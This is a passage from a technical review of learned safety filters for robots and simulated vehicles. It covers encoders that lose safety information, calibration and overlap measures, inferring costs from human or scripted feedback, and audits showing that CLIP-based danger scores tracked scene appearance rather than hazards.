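Labelling frames is easier than writing a classical margin function. A person only has to recognise Skittles on the table, and the reachability calculation identifies which earlier movements made the spill inevitable. This works only if the failure is visible in the images and the encoder preserves that information.

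UNISafe came closest to working without failure labels. In one test, Seo and colleagues trained it on 1,000 simulated drives that never entered a forbidden strip. The filter learned to avoid the strip as unfamiliar, with an average accuracy of 94% across safe and unsafe states. But keeping the strip out of the training data required knowing where it was. Labels still helped in the block task, where a filter trained only on successful runs failed 28% of the time, compared with 20% for UNISafe with labelled failures.

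In the car tasks, leaving the mapped area was safe but unfamiliar, so UNISafe would have treated it as a failure. The researchers avoided this by using the car's true position from the simulator to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the area. Without access to that position, the filter would have been more conservative.

Classical Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is unaffected when the agent acts on a latent state, as long as the filter has the true state, the dynamics and the failure set. It is undefined if any of these is missing. Versions computed on a latent state can perform almost as well as a filter with the true state when the recordings cover the environment well, but they don't guarantee safety, because the world model, the classifier and Q can all be wrong.

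Without labels there is no ℓ(z), so the original filter and the latent control barrier function are undefined. UNISafe can still run, but it measures unfamiliarity instead of harm. Its Jenga recordings included 90 failures. If nobody had labelled them, the networks could have learned to predict a collapsing tower with little disagreement, and the filter would have allowed the collapse because it was familiar.

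## Safety information that a learned representation loses

A latent safety filter can only distinguish situations that its encoder maps to different latent states. In the ball maze, suppose the encoder produces the same latent state whether the block is straight ahead of the ball or around the corner. A filter that receives only this latent state and the proposed push must make the same decision in both scenes. If it allows the push, the ball hits the block when the block is straight ahead, and if it rejects the push, the ball brakes unnecessarily when the block is around the corner.

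Mootz and colleagues state a short proposition about safety filters that use only the latent state and the action. In it, Φ(x) is the latent state that the sensors and encoder produce from the true state x, and r(z, u) is the filter's decision about action u in latent state z. If Φ(x) = Φ(x′), then r(Φ(x), u) = r(Φ(x′), u) for every action u. So if u is safe in x but unsafe in x′, every such filter is wrong about one of the two states. This applies to Q, control barrier functions and UNISafe's uncertainty score, because they all take only these inputs. A better classifier or a stricter threshold can change which state the filter gets wrong, but cannot remove the error.

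Safety information can be missing from the observation or lost in the encoder. A colour image of an opaque bottle doesn't show whether there is rice inside, so no encoder can recover that from the image. If a block in a maze is visible in the camera image but absent from the latent state, the encoder dropped it, and another encoder could still recover it from the same image.

When the observation lacks the information, a designer can add a sensor or use earlier observations, such as a recording of somebody filling the bottle. A designer can also work with probabilities. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* takes this approach ("latent" here means hidden, not encoded). It uses statistics of the observed variables to keep the long-term risk within a tolerance, and tests the method in numerical simulations.

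### Why learning to predict is not enough

An encoder trained for prediction can still leave out things that affect the future. Many world models learn to predict the next latent state rather than the next image, and the encoder itself produces that target. If the encoder leaves the block out of every latent state, the targets omit it too, and the predictor can often predict them just as accurately without it.

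In the extreme case, the encoder gives every image the same latent state, which makes prediction perfect but useless. Designers prevent this by adding a training term that forces the latent states to spread out. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict latent states without reconstructing images. They prove that, for some systems, an encoder can do as well as possible on both prediction and spread and still drop every unstable direction, meaning any direction in which a small deviation grows unless the controller corrects it.

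For example, a state might consist of two numbers. At every step, the first doubles, the second halves, and the agent's action shifts both. If an encoder keeps only the second number, rescaled to the required spread, the next latent state is exactly predictable. But the first number can grow without limit, and a controller that uses only the latent state cannot respond.

The proof shows only that training can end with such an encoder. Toso and colleagues tested the standard method on balancing a pole on a cart. A controller derived from a linear approximation of the learned model failed in all 10 trials. Planners that searched for action sequences in the same kind of model succeeded in at least 9 of 10. The encoders had therefore kept enough information about the pole for planning, but the models were too inaccurate near the balance point for the linear controller.

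Their remedy is to train another network to reconstruct the agent's actions from the latent states at the start and end of a short stretch of time. With this addition, the linear controller succeeded in all 10 trials. For linear systems, they prove that if the reconstruction is perfect, the encoder keeps every direction in which the actions can move the state during that stretch.

Action reconstruction helps preserve information only about things the agent can move. Pushing the ball never moves the block, so an encoder can usually support action reconstruction without representing the block. Mootz and colleagues trained the world model for their maze planner with this same combination of prediction and action reconstruction, and the model's encoder dropped the block.

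### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues used a real robot arm to study what happens when the observations themselves lack safety information. They distinguish an *estimation gap*, where the observations do not show whether the robot is currently violating a constraint, from a *prediction gap*, where the observations show a failure once it happens but not early enough to prevent it.

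The wax experiment tested an estimation gap. The arm's task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it before the wax overheated. One filter learned from colour images alone and another from colour and infrared images. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of its trials. With only 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the infrared filter's success rate extends down to 80%. Each trial ended with a safe lift or when the filter's own classifier reported overheating, so these figures measure whether the backup policy had learned to lift the pan rather than how hot the wax became.

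A simulated version suggests why the backup policy might leave the pan where it is. A vehicle starts inside a hot disk and has to leave before it overheats. In colour images, an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the disk. The backup policy trained with infrared accelerated out of the disk, while the one trained on colour images stopped inside it, where the vehicle never looked burnt. The simulator computed correct labels from the vehicle's true heat, but the policy trained on colour images learned to avoid images that showed overheating rather than overheating itself.

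To test spill prediction in the rice experiment, the researchers switched off the filter and had the robot pour from a full bottle 50 times. A world model estimated the risk of a spill for each chunk of 16 actions. For more than half of the chunks that caused a spill, the colour-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 20%. The model that also used touch-sensor data made this mistake once.

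### Measuring what an observation reveals

To detect estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues estimate the *mutual information* between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the safety label, which measures uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. I/H(Y) is the fraction of the initial uncertainty that the observation removes. It is 0 if the observation contains no information about the label and 1 if it determines the label.

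For the wax, colour images scored 0.221 and infrared images 0.801. The difference looked much smaller in ordinary accuracy, 87% against 97%, because a classifier can score well by calling nearly everything safe when unsafe moments are rare. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe moments equal weight, colour-only accuracy fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The estimate comes from a linear classifier trained on the encoder's output. It is a lower bound, so a low score may mean that the output contains the information in a form the classifier can't use. The calculation also needs safety labels, so it cannot detect a harm that nobody has labelled.

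Mutual information with the current label does not detect prediction gaps. In the rice task, colour images scored 0.962, because spilled rice is easy to see. To check for prediction gaps, the researchers had each world model predict 16 steps ahead without new images and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. The overall F1 scores were almost equal, at 0.988 for colour alone and 0.991 with touch. But when the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time and the colour-only model about 25%. Without the touch model for comparison, a designer would have seen the score of 0.988 and little sign of a problem.

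### Extra sensors in training and conformal calibration

Kim and colleagues address the estimation gap by using the infrared camera only during training. The world model receives colour images but has to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It intervened earlier and at more varied temperatures than the filter that used infrared at run time, because colour images still did not show how hot the wax was. The extra training therefore gave the robot a better backup policy, but not a reliable way to judge when to use it.

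This remedy moves the dependence on privileged information from run time to training. The infrared camera provided both the reconstruction targets and the safety labels, and the researchers included it because they already knew that heat was the danger.

*Conformal calibration* addressed the prediction gap by setting a stricter threshold, without changing the world model. The model had predicted a probability of spilling for each of 50 recorded spills, and the sixth-lowest of these became the threshold. If a new spill comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions when ranked with theirs. The chance that it falls below the threshold and the filter allows it is therefore at most 6/51, or about 12%.

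The calculation works with any model, but a poor model makes the filter refuse more pours than necessary. With the touch sensor, the filter refused pours with a predicted risk of 24% or more. The colour-only filter had to refuse them at 2% or more, which is why it refused most pours from an empty bottle.

### Overlap

Conformal calibration limits how many unsafe actions a filter accepts, but not how many safe ones it refuses. Mootz and colleagues set out to measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse because it relies on a latent state, using only recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. Latent states are continuous, so two recordings almost never share exactly the same one. The researchers therefore group recordings with similar latent states and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe action.

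Suppose one cell has 8 safe and 2 unsafe actions, and another has 10 safe actions and no unsafe ones. The overlap is 8/18, or about 0.44. A filter that gives one decision per cell and must accept no unsafe action has to refuse everything in the first cell, including the 8 safe actions, but can accept everything in the second. The same reasoning proves that, for any set of cells, the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse.

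The result depends on cell size. In the maze, the researchers divided 96,000 recorded actions into 900 cells, or about 107 per cell. Roughly one action in six was unsafe, so a cell that mixed actions at random would almost certainly contain an unsafe one. Doubling the number of latent groups lowered the overlap of the planner's latent state from about 0.96 to about 0.85. Overlap is therefore better for comparing encoders at the same resolution than for predicting how often a real filter will refuse. The filters they ran read the exact latent state and could make different decisions within a cell.

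### Where the labels enter

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels in the maze. The first trains only a classifier on the planner's existing latent state. The second also uses the labels to train the world model, so the planner and the filter share a latent state shaped by both. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate safety encoder, which reads the same observations and outputs 20 numbers.

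For each design, they trained the same small classifier and calibrated it to accept at most 2% of hazards. They also tested it on 600 scene pairs, in which moving the block turns a safe action into an unsafe one. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the action in the unsafe scene and allows it in the safe one.

| Measure | Planner's latent state | Jointly trained latent state | Separate safety encoder |
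|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| All hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Block hazards accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Goals reached by the planner | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The planner's latent state had almost no trace of the block. Moving the block changed the latent state by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between different scenes. The filter refused both scenes in 484 of the 600 pairs. In the other 116 it allowed both, and so allowed a collision each time.

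Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped surprisingly little. The world model's encoder still also learned from prediction and action reconstruction, while the separate encoder learned only from safety labels. But the experiment also changed the encoder's architecture and the size of the latent state, so it does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, the limit set in calibration, but the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. This is possible because the limit applies to all hazards together. The walls never move, so the ball's position and velocity are often enough to predict that it will hit one. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 hazards involve walls and 100 involve the block. A filter that accepts 5 of the wall hazards and 15 of the block hazards accepts 2% overall but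 15% of the block hazards. A designer who checked only the overall rate would not discover that the filter had failed to account for the block.

Calibrating separately for block hazards would expose the problem, but the designer would first have to know that they are a separate kind of hazard. It would also make the filter reject more safe actions, because calibration cannot restore the block missing from the representation.

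In tests with the planner, the ball reached 72% of reachable goals with the separate encoder's filter, the same as with no filter. The filter reduced the share of episodes ending in a wall contact from 37% to 6%, and in a block contact from 11% to 1%. The other two filters had fewer contacts in total (4% of episodes for the planner's latent state and 1% for the jointly trained one), but with them the ball missed more than 60% of reachable goals. The separate encoder was therefore the most useful design.

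These results also depend on how well the classifiers use the information they receive. The same type of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the full true state, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. The calibration also used random actions, so the 2% limit does not formally cover the planner's actions.

The study covers one environment and one world model, and the two designs that dropped the block were each trained only once. The best design also relied completely on privileged state during training, because its encoder learned from the simulator's labels to keep the block.

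### Certificates on lossy encoders

Control theorists have asked whether a guarantee proved for the latent state can still hold for the real system. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) start by defining a latent state as safe only if no unsafe physical state maps to it. If even one unsafe state maps to the same latent state as a group of safe ones, the whole group is treated as unsafe.

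The guarantee can also allow for errors in the learned dynamics. Suppose a barrier function changes by at most L per unit of distance in the latent space, the latent dynamics are wrong by at most γ, and the barrier's value may fall at a rate of at most α times that value. The guarantee then needs a margin of Lγ/α, which is 0.05 when L = 2, γ = 0.1 and α = 4. With these values, if every latent state where the barrier is above −0.05 also passes the strict rule, a system that starts in this region stays safe.

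*Latent Safety Filters* shows why a small model error does not guarantee safety. In its main example, the state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. True safety is h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂, where ℓ is positive and a negative h means harm. The coordinate x₁ stays at 0. If x₂ also starts at 0, it stays there and h stays at 1, but if x₂ starts slightly above 0, it grows exponentially and h falls without limit. The latent state is 0 in both cases and the latent model predicts it perfectly, so the model error γ is 0.

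In this system, a hidden coordinate grows without limit and keeps making the system less safe, but leaves no trace in the latent state. No function of the latent state can therefore be a valid safety certificate, and no monitor can detect the failure, even with the full history of latent states and actions. The result requires all of these conditions. For instance, if the hidden coordinate affected the visible one, a monitor could estimate it from how the latent state moves.

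If the hidden coordinate stays within bounds, a certificate can still work with a second margin, the *fibre defect*. Among reachable states that share a latent state, this is the most that true safety can fall below its value at a chosen reference state. In one example, the barrier value is 0.5 and the defect is 0.4, so true safety is at least 0.1. When the hidden coordinate settles less strongly, true safety can fall below zero while the barrier value is still 0.5. With yes-or-no labels like those in the maze, the defect is 1 whenever a safe and an unsafe state share a latent state. It therefore cannot show which of two imperfect encoders is better, so Mootz and colleagues count the overlap instead.

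The paper also simulates a pole balanced on a cart that must stay on a track. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and speed gives identical latent histories for a cart that starts at rest in the centre and one that starts 1.5 metres to the side, already moving. The carts leave the track at opposite ends, the first after 9 seconds and the second after 1.8 seconds.

The researchers trained 30 pairs of encoders on this task. In each pair, one encoder had an extra training term that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent state. The extra term reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03, although the average model error was slightly higher. At the chosen rate α, the estimated margins left some room for a safety guarantee with 29 of the 30 encoders that had the extra term, and with none of the 29 ordinary encoders in the comparison. The controllers kept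 the cart on the track with all but one of the 60 encoders, so the difference was in what the theory could support, not in how the controllers behaved. The encoders received the true state as input, which an agent with a camera would not have.

Sensor noise requires a separate correction. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checks a latent certificate against every state within the measurement error instead of only the best estimate. A simulated drone carrying a hanging load flew through a gate without a collision in all 5 runs with this check, but in only 1 of 5 when the filter checked just the best estimate. In 4.1% of individual safety checks, the best estimate passed but the full set did not. The learned dynamics were too inaccurate for a formal guarantee. Better sensors would shrink the set of possible states, but they would not separate states that the encoder merges.

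### What this does to latent filters

If an encoder drops safety information, a latent filter calibrated on labelled failures still limits accepted hazards on average, but it refuses more safe actions and may miss most hazards of one kind. If the harm is invisible while it is happening, the filter can cause the wrong behaviour even with correct labels, as when the vehicle stopped inside the hot disk. A formal certificate is undefined if the encoder hides a coordinate that can make the system less safe without limit.

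The separate safety encoder and the infrared training both restored much of the missing information, but in each case someone had already decided that collisions or heat mattered. A designer who hasn't specified the unsafe states doesn't know which details the encoder has to keep. Mutual information, overlap and the fibre defect can't be used to choose those details, because calculating each one requires a safety label or a safety function.

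## Replacing simulator labels with people and with vision-language models

Outside a simulator, a person can supply the safety labels by watching the agent and reporting when it does harm. But training can take millions of steps, too many for people to judge, so some researchers have looked for ways to turn a small number of human judgements into a safety label for every step. Others have tried to replace the person with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which can score how well a camera image matches a sentence describing danger.

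### One verdict for a whole stretch of behaviour

RLSF, the method in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, infers the cost of each step from an evaluator's judgements of whether segments of behaviour, which can be as long as an episode, are safe. Since one unsafe step makes a whole segment unsafe, the method has to work out which step made the segment unsafe, a problem known as credit assignment.

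The direct approach is to train a network to estimate the probability p that each step is safe. A stretch of k steps is safe only if every step in it is, so

P(stretch is safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

Training would adjust the network until these products matched the verdicts. This becomes unstable for long stretches because the product approaches zero. If the network gives each of 500 steps a 95% chance of being safe, the whole stretch has about a 1 in 140 billion chance of being safe.

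RLSF instead copies the verdict onto every step in the stretch and trains an ordinary classifier on the individual steps. Many of these labels are wrong, but only in one direction. An unsafe step can occur only in an unsafe stretch, so it always gets the right label, while a harmless step gets a mixture. With enough data, the best estimate for a step is

p = g / (g + b),

where g is how often the step occurs in stretches judged safe and b is how often it occurs in stretches judged unsafe. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if p is below ½, and 0 otherwise.

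Suppose the ball in the maze rolls down a corridor 100 times, 70 of them in safe episodes, meaning episodes without a collision. Then p is 0.7 and the corridor has a cost of 0. If the block stands just beyond the corridor and only 30 of the 100 times are in safe episodes, p is 0.3 and the corridor has a cost of 1, although rolling down it does no harm.

The inferred cost can therefore be too high but never too low, so a policy that stays within budget on the inferred cost also stays within budget on the true cost. This holds only if the feedback covers every state and action and the evaluator never misses an unsafe step. The classifier in effect takes a majority vote, so if a person overlooks a certain kind of collision 60% of the time, and nothing else in those episodes is unsafe, the classifier assigns that kind of collision a cost of 0.

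In the experiments, the evaluator was a script that read the simulator's true cost. The script judged every step separately in the tasks with small obstacles, because the agent touches them only briefly, and in the driving tasks, because an untrained driver is so unsafe that every long stretch would have been unsafe. In these tasks, the method did not have to work out which steps made a longer stretch unsafe. A single judgment for a whole episode was therefore tested only on tasks that limit the agent's position or speed.

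The table compares RLSF with a Lagrangian method that received the true cost. It measures safety by the share of steps that broke the rule, or by the total cost where the task allows a budget.

| Task | Each verdict covers | Reward, inferred cost | Reward, known cost | Safety, inferred cost | Safety, known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | An episode | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| HalfCheetah | An episode | 2,113 | 2,787 | 0.06% | 0.42% |
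| Walker2d | An episode | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| Car Goal (budget 40) | A step | 24.3 | 27.4 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| Point Push (budget 35) | A step | 2.7 | 6.0 | 30.5 | 26.1 |

This comparison understates RLSF's performance, because RLSF's figures are averages over six runs, while the known-cost figures come from the best run. RLSF's lower rewards are partly due to the inflated cost. Raising the cost limit to compensate improved performance on one task, but raising it too far voids the guarantee.

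The inferred cost also transferred to another robot. The researchers learned it from a simple simulated robot called Point, using only the inputs that describe the surroundings, and then used it to train a four-legged robot with no new feedback. In the goal task, the four-legged robot had a total cost of 37.3 and a reward of 1.20, compared with 40.9 and 1.45 for one trained on the true cost. One round of labelling might therefore serve several robots that do the same task with the same sensors.

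### When the budget is unknown too

RLSF requires the designer to supply the budget, but *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) does not. Its evaluator labels an episode safe if the total cost is within a budget that the learner never receives. A single unsafe step no longer determines the label, so how much a step is to blame for an unsafe episode depends on what happened before it.

TraCeS, their method, uses a network that keeps a running summary of the episode. After each step, the network estimates the probability that the episode up to that point counts as safe. The credit for a step is the ratio of the new estimate to the old one:

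credit at step t = P(safe up to t) / P(safe up to t − 1).

If the estimates after three consecutive steps are 0.96, 0.96 and 0.48, the last two steps have credits of 1 and 0.5. Multiplying all the credits cancels the intermediate estimates and leaves the estimate for the whole episode. Training can then compare that estimate with the evaluator's label, and the network learns a separate credit for each step.

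The Lagrangian method then uses the logarithm of each credit in place of the cost. Low and Kumar require the average total of these logarithms to stay above log 0.9. Without discounting, this would keep the average estimated probability of safety at 90% or more. But they discount later steps, which loosens the requirement, so the average can fall below 90%.

On all 12 tasks tested, TraCeS kept the average cost below the hidden budget of 25. It earned somewhat less reward than a Lagrangian method that was given the cost and the budget, with 43.2 against 46.6 on one circling task and 2,211 against 2,682 for a walking robot. The inferred cost usually peaked just after the true total cost passed 25, so the network had learned the budget from the labels alone.

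Low and Kumar also used a script as the evaluator. Before the agent started learning, they trained the network to about 95% accuracy on existing recordings that a script had also labelled. The script's labels were always right, and it could tell an episode with 25 unsafe steps from one with 26, which a person watching several hundred steps probably couldn't do.

TraCeS used roughly 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories per task on the eight tasks for which Low and Kumar give counts in their main comparison. If each label took a minute, a person would need 46 to 97 hours per task. RLSF reduces the work by collecting labels only for episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states. In one comparison, this took about 1,950 queries and worked better than choosing 2,000 episodes at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

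### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

A person can also show the agent what to do. In *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, an expert demonstrates how to earn a high reward without breaking the constraint. The method compares these demonstrations with the behaviour of an agent that pursues reward without regard to the constraint. It adds a cost where the agent goes and the expert does not, retrains the agent, and repeats until the two behave alike. For example, if every demonstrator walks around a patch of floor that would have been a shortcut, crossing it probably breaks the constraint.

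The inference assumes that the expert would have taken the shortcut if it were safe. If the expert takes the long way out of habit, the agent learns a constraint that doesn't exist. The method also can't identify harmful behavior that wouldn't earn the agent more reward. If neither the expert nor the agent has a reason to go near the stairs, comparing their behavior can't reveal that the stairs are dangerous, and a later task might take the agent down them.

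Low and Kumar object that real recordings often include clumsy and unsafe behaviour, which violates the assumption that the expert is skilled and careful. A person may also be unable to demonstrate the task, because a robot arm moves differently from a human one. In most published tests, the expert is a program trained with access to the true constraint, so the information still comes from the simulator.

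### A person who blocks actions

Judging an episode after it ends can't prevent harm during that episode. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn Atari games and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle in Pong too close to the bottom of the screen. The program replaced the blocked action with a safe one and penalized the agent for trying it.

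After the person had watched for about four hours, a classifier trained on those decisions, called the *blocker*, took over for the rest of training. The blocker prevented all simple catastrophes without slowing the agent's learning. It only reduced the number of more complex ones, because the agent found situations that the blocker misclassified. A learner that explores widely tends to find the errors in a fixed classifier, much as the latent filters learned to exploit errors in a world model.

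This experiment used a real person, so it gives a more informative measure of human labour than the scripted experiments. Suppose a blocker needs 1,000 examples of dangerous actions, and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. The person has to watch 10 million actions, which takes 185 hours at 15 actions per second. If one action in a million is dangerous, it takes about 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. Saunders and colleagues concluded that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of labour.

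The method requires more human effort as accidents become rarer, so it requires the most for systems that are already fairly safe. Letting the agent decide when to ask a mentor, instead of having someone watch throughout, could reduce the number of questions.

### Scoring images against sentences

A vision-language model could monitor the camera images instead of a person, at almost no cost. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that an image and its caption produce vectors pointing in similar directions. A designer can write a few sentences describing safe driving and a few describing danger, then measure how closely each camera image matches each group. This requires no labels or coordinates. CLIP stays *frozen*, meaning that nobody trains it further for the task.

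Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, presented these scores in June as an early warning of collisions. They pointed out that a driving simulator reports a cost only when a collision has begun, and that the Lagrange multiplier λ, the price on harm, rises only after that. Their method used CLIP in three ways:

- The similarity to four safe sentences added a bonus to the reward.
- A confidence value, κ, scaled the bonus down when the two groups of sentences matched about equally well.
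- The average similarity to four danger sentences entered the update for λ, to raise the price on harm before collisions mounted up.

The experiments also kept the simulator's cost signal, and the agent acted on a vector of sensor readings. The experiments therefore tested CLIP as an addition to the simulator's labels, and even a clear success would not have shown that CLIP could replace them.

As evidence that the danger score gives early warning, Tetteh and Fleming showed one simulated race in which it rose several steps before the cost did. They also tested the method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where they counted an episode as catastrophic if its total cost exceeded four times the budget. On the medium setting, the share of catastrophic episodes fell from 41% to 26%.

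In September, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, reported a less favourable set of results. They compared the full method with an ordinary Lagrangian one in MetaDrive and in Bullet Safety-Gym, where a simulated car has to reach a goal:

| Setting | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
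| MetaDrive Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet car | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The improvement on the medium setting disappeared, and catastrophes more than doubled on the easy one, although that comparison used three training runs per method. On the hard setting, catastrophes fell by 12.2 points across ten runs, but two sets of identically configured runs differed by 8.2 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Some of it may also come from agents doing less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

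The June paper's main result, from a simulated racing task, fared worse. The paper had reported that its method earned a reward of about 32 at a cost within budget, while ordinary constrained methods earned almost nothing. But that reward included the CLIP bonus, and without it the same kind of agent earned 0.06. No trained agent completed even one of the track's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes, and the agents with lower costs had mostly just driven a shorter distance.

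### Why the warning never arrived

The danger score could not have given advance warning of a collision through λ, because the method averages the score over episodes within each 20,000-step round of training. Averaging removes the information about whether the score rose before or after a collision, so even a perfect collision predictor would lose its timing.

The effect was also tiny. The danger score averaged 0.624, so with a reference level of 0.5 and a weight of 0.01, it added 0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5) ≈ 0.0012 to the gap between measured cost and budget. That gap was typically about 15. In 8,572 rounds of training, the extra term never changed whether the update pushed λ up or down.

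Tetteh and Fleming also checked the scores themselves on the racing task. They compared steps shortly before a contact with other steps, using windows of 1 to 40 steps. If a danger score gives warning, a step before a contact should have the higher score more than half the time. In all 96 combinations of score, window and agent, it had the higher score less than half the time. They did not run this test on MetaDrive, so it doesn't explain the result on the hard setting.

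A score that reliably falls before a collision could still be a useful warning, because a designer can reverse its sign. In an October audit, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found that κ does fall before contacts on the racing task, and asked why.

### The matching and placebo design

The audit used the value of κ that the trained agents had received. If m is the average similarity to the safe sentences minus the average similarity to the danger sentences, then

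κ = |2σ(100m) − 1|,

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A margin m of 0.02 gives a κ of 0.76, and a margin of 0.01 gives 0.46. Because of the absolute value, a margin of −0.02 also gives 0.76, so a frame that clearly matches danger gets the same confidence as one that clearly matches safety. From the driver's viewpoint, the margin was positive in 99% of frames, so a fall in κ nearly always meant a smaller margin.

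An agent trained on κ might change its driving in response, which would make it hard to tell whether κ predicts contacts or causes them. The researchers avoided this by scoring drives by agents that had never received κ. They then analysed the contacts as follows:

1. They found 130 moments when a contact began after at least 20 steps without one, in 180 episodes by three agents.
2. They measured κ at intervals before each contact.
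3. For each contact, they picked a *placebo*, a moment in the same episode with no contact, and measured κ around it in the same way.
4. They subtracted the placebo values, which removed anything that affected the whole episode.

κ was lower than the placebo for about 20 steps before contact, by roughly 0.16. It stayed at about the same level throughout, whereas the reading of a hazard detector would be expected to change faster as the car closed in.

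The researchers tested whether the fall in κ reflected only the distance to an obstacle. They compared each frame before a contact with contact-free frames in which the nearest hazard was at a similar distance, then repeated the comparison with frames also matched on direction and estimated time to contact. The difference stayed between 0.131 and 0.153, though it should have vanished if κ measured only this geometry. κ therefore contained some information about an approaching contact beyond the position of the nearest hazard.

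### What the score was tracking

That information could come from a visible danger or something else that tends to precede a crash. All eight sentences describe a car, and most mention a racecar or a track. A car that is about to crash has often turned away from the track, so its camera image looks less like the scene that the sentences describe. Tetteh and Fleming tested this explanation with CLIP ViT-B/32, the small version that their method uses.

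The fall was largest, at 1.37 standard deviations, when the nearest hazard was far away. When the hazard was near, the fall was only 0.34 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Sentences about the car's position on the track produced clear falls, but the two sentences that mention a collision without describing the track did not.

Rewriting the sentences gave the most direct evidence. The researchers scored the same stored frames each time:

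| Sentences | Example | Change before contact, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safe group | The racecar is centred on the track | −0.53 | −0.87 to −0.19 |
| Negated safe group | The racecar is not centred on the track | −0.51 | −0.84 to −0.17 |
| Absurd | The racecar is made of cheese | −0.36 | −0.73 to 0.00 |
| Unrelated | A bowl of fruit on a table | +0.44 | +0.03 to +0.86 |

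Negating the sentences made almost no difference, so the score depended little on whether they described safe driving or its opposite. Replacing the racecar in the sentences with fruit reversed the change in score. Before a contact, the frames looked less like a car on a racetrack and slightly more like anything else.

In another test, the researchers scored each frame by its average similarity to all eight sentences, without separating the safe sentences from the danger ones. Before contacts, this common score fell 73% as much as the margin did. It doesn't account for 73% of the margin's fall, because the margin subtracts one group's average from the other, which cancels whatever they have in common. The original grouping still mattered somewhat, since its margin had the third-largest fall among all 70 ways of dividing the sentences into two groups of four.

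Simple image statistics also changed before contacts. Variation between pixels changed about half as much as the margin, and edge density about two-thirds as much. Three agents were too few to establish whether CLIP was better than either statistic.

The camera's position also mattered. When the researchers rendered the same drives from four viewpoints, the score fell clearly only in the driver's view. In MetaDrive's own top-down view, it didn't fall at any of 51 points in time around 416 contacts. In a task where a robot avoids flat discs on the floor, the score fell clearly only in the overhead views. A designer therefore can't assume that a score that works with one camera will work with another, even when the events are identical.

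### A constant in place of the score

Agents on MetaDrive's hard setting had fewer catastrophes with CLIP, although κ seemed to give no warning there. To find out whether κ was responsible, the audit trained agents with four versions of it:

| Version of κ | Training runs | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| No CLIP | 10 | 28.1% |
| Computed from the current frame | 10 | 19.2% |
| Fixed at 0.85 | 15 | 17.6% |
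| Copied from a different episode | 15 | 21.0% |

Agents with a fixed value did about as well as agents with the real one. The difference of 1.6 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.71), although Tetteh and Fleming caution that this does not prove the two equivalent. Agents with a fixed value had significantly fewer catastrophes than those without CLIP (p = 0.036), but the experiment was too small to estimate the size of that effect reliably.

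They conclude that the improvement does not require visual information from the current frame, which may go too far. In the September version of the method, κ multiplies a second CLIP score, the similarity to the safe sentences. If the October agents received the same kind of bonus, their reward depended partly on the image even when κ was fixed. The experiment shows that κ does not have to track the scene, but another control, with the whole bonus held constant, would be needed to show that the CLIP score does not have to either.

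A lower crash rate is poor evidence that a score detects danger. Someone who compared only the agents with and without CLIP would have concluded that the vision-language model recognised hazards.

### Other encoders

The audit's explanation applies only to the small CLIP model. In that model's text space, a safe sentence is on average as close to a danger sentence as to another safe one (similarity 0.883 in both cases), so the model barely separates the two groups. A larger version, ViT-L/14, separates them better. With the same sentences and frames, its danger score rose by 0.84 standard deviations before contacts, and the rise held in all 200 repetitions with different placebo moments.

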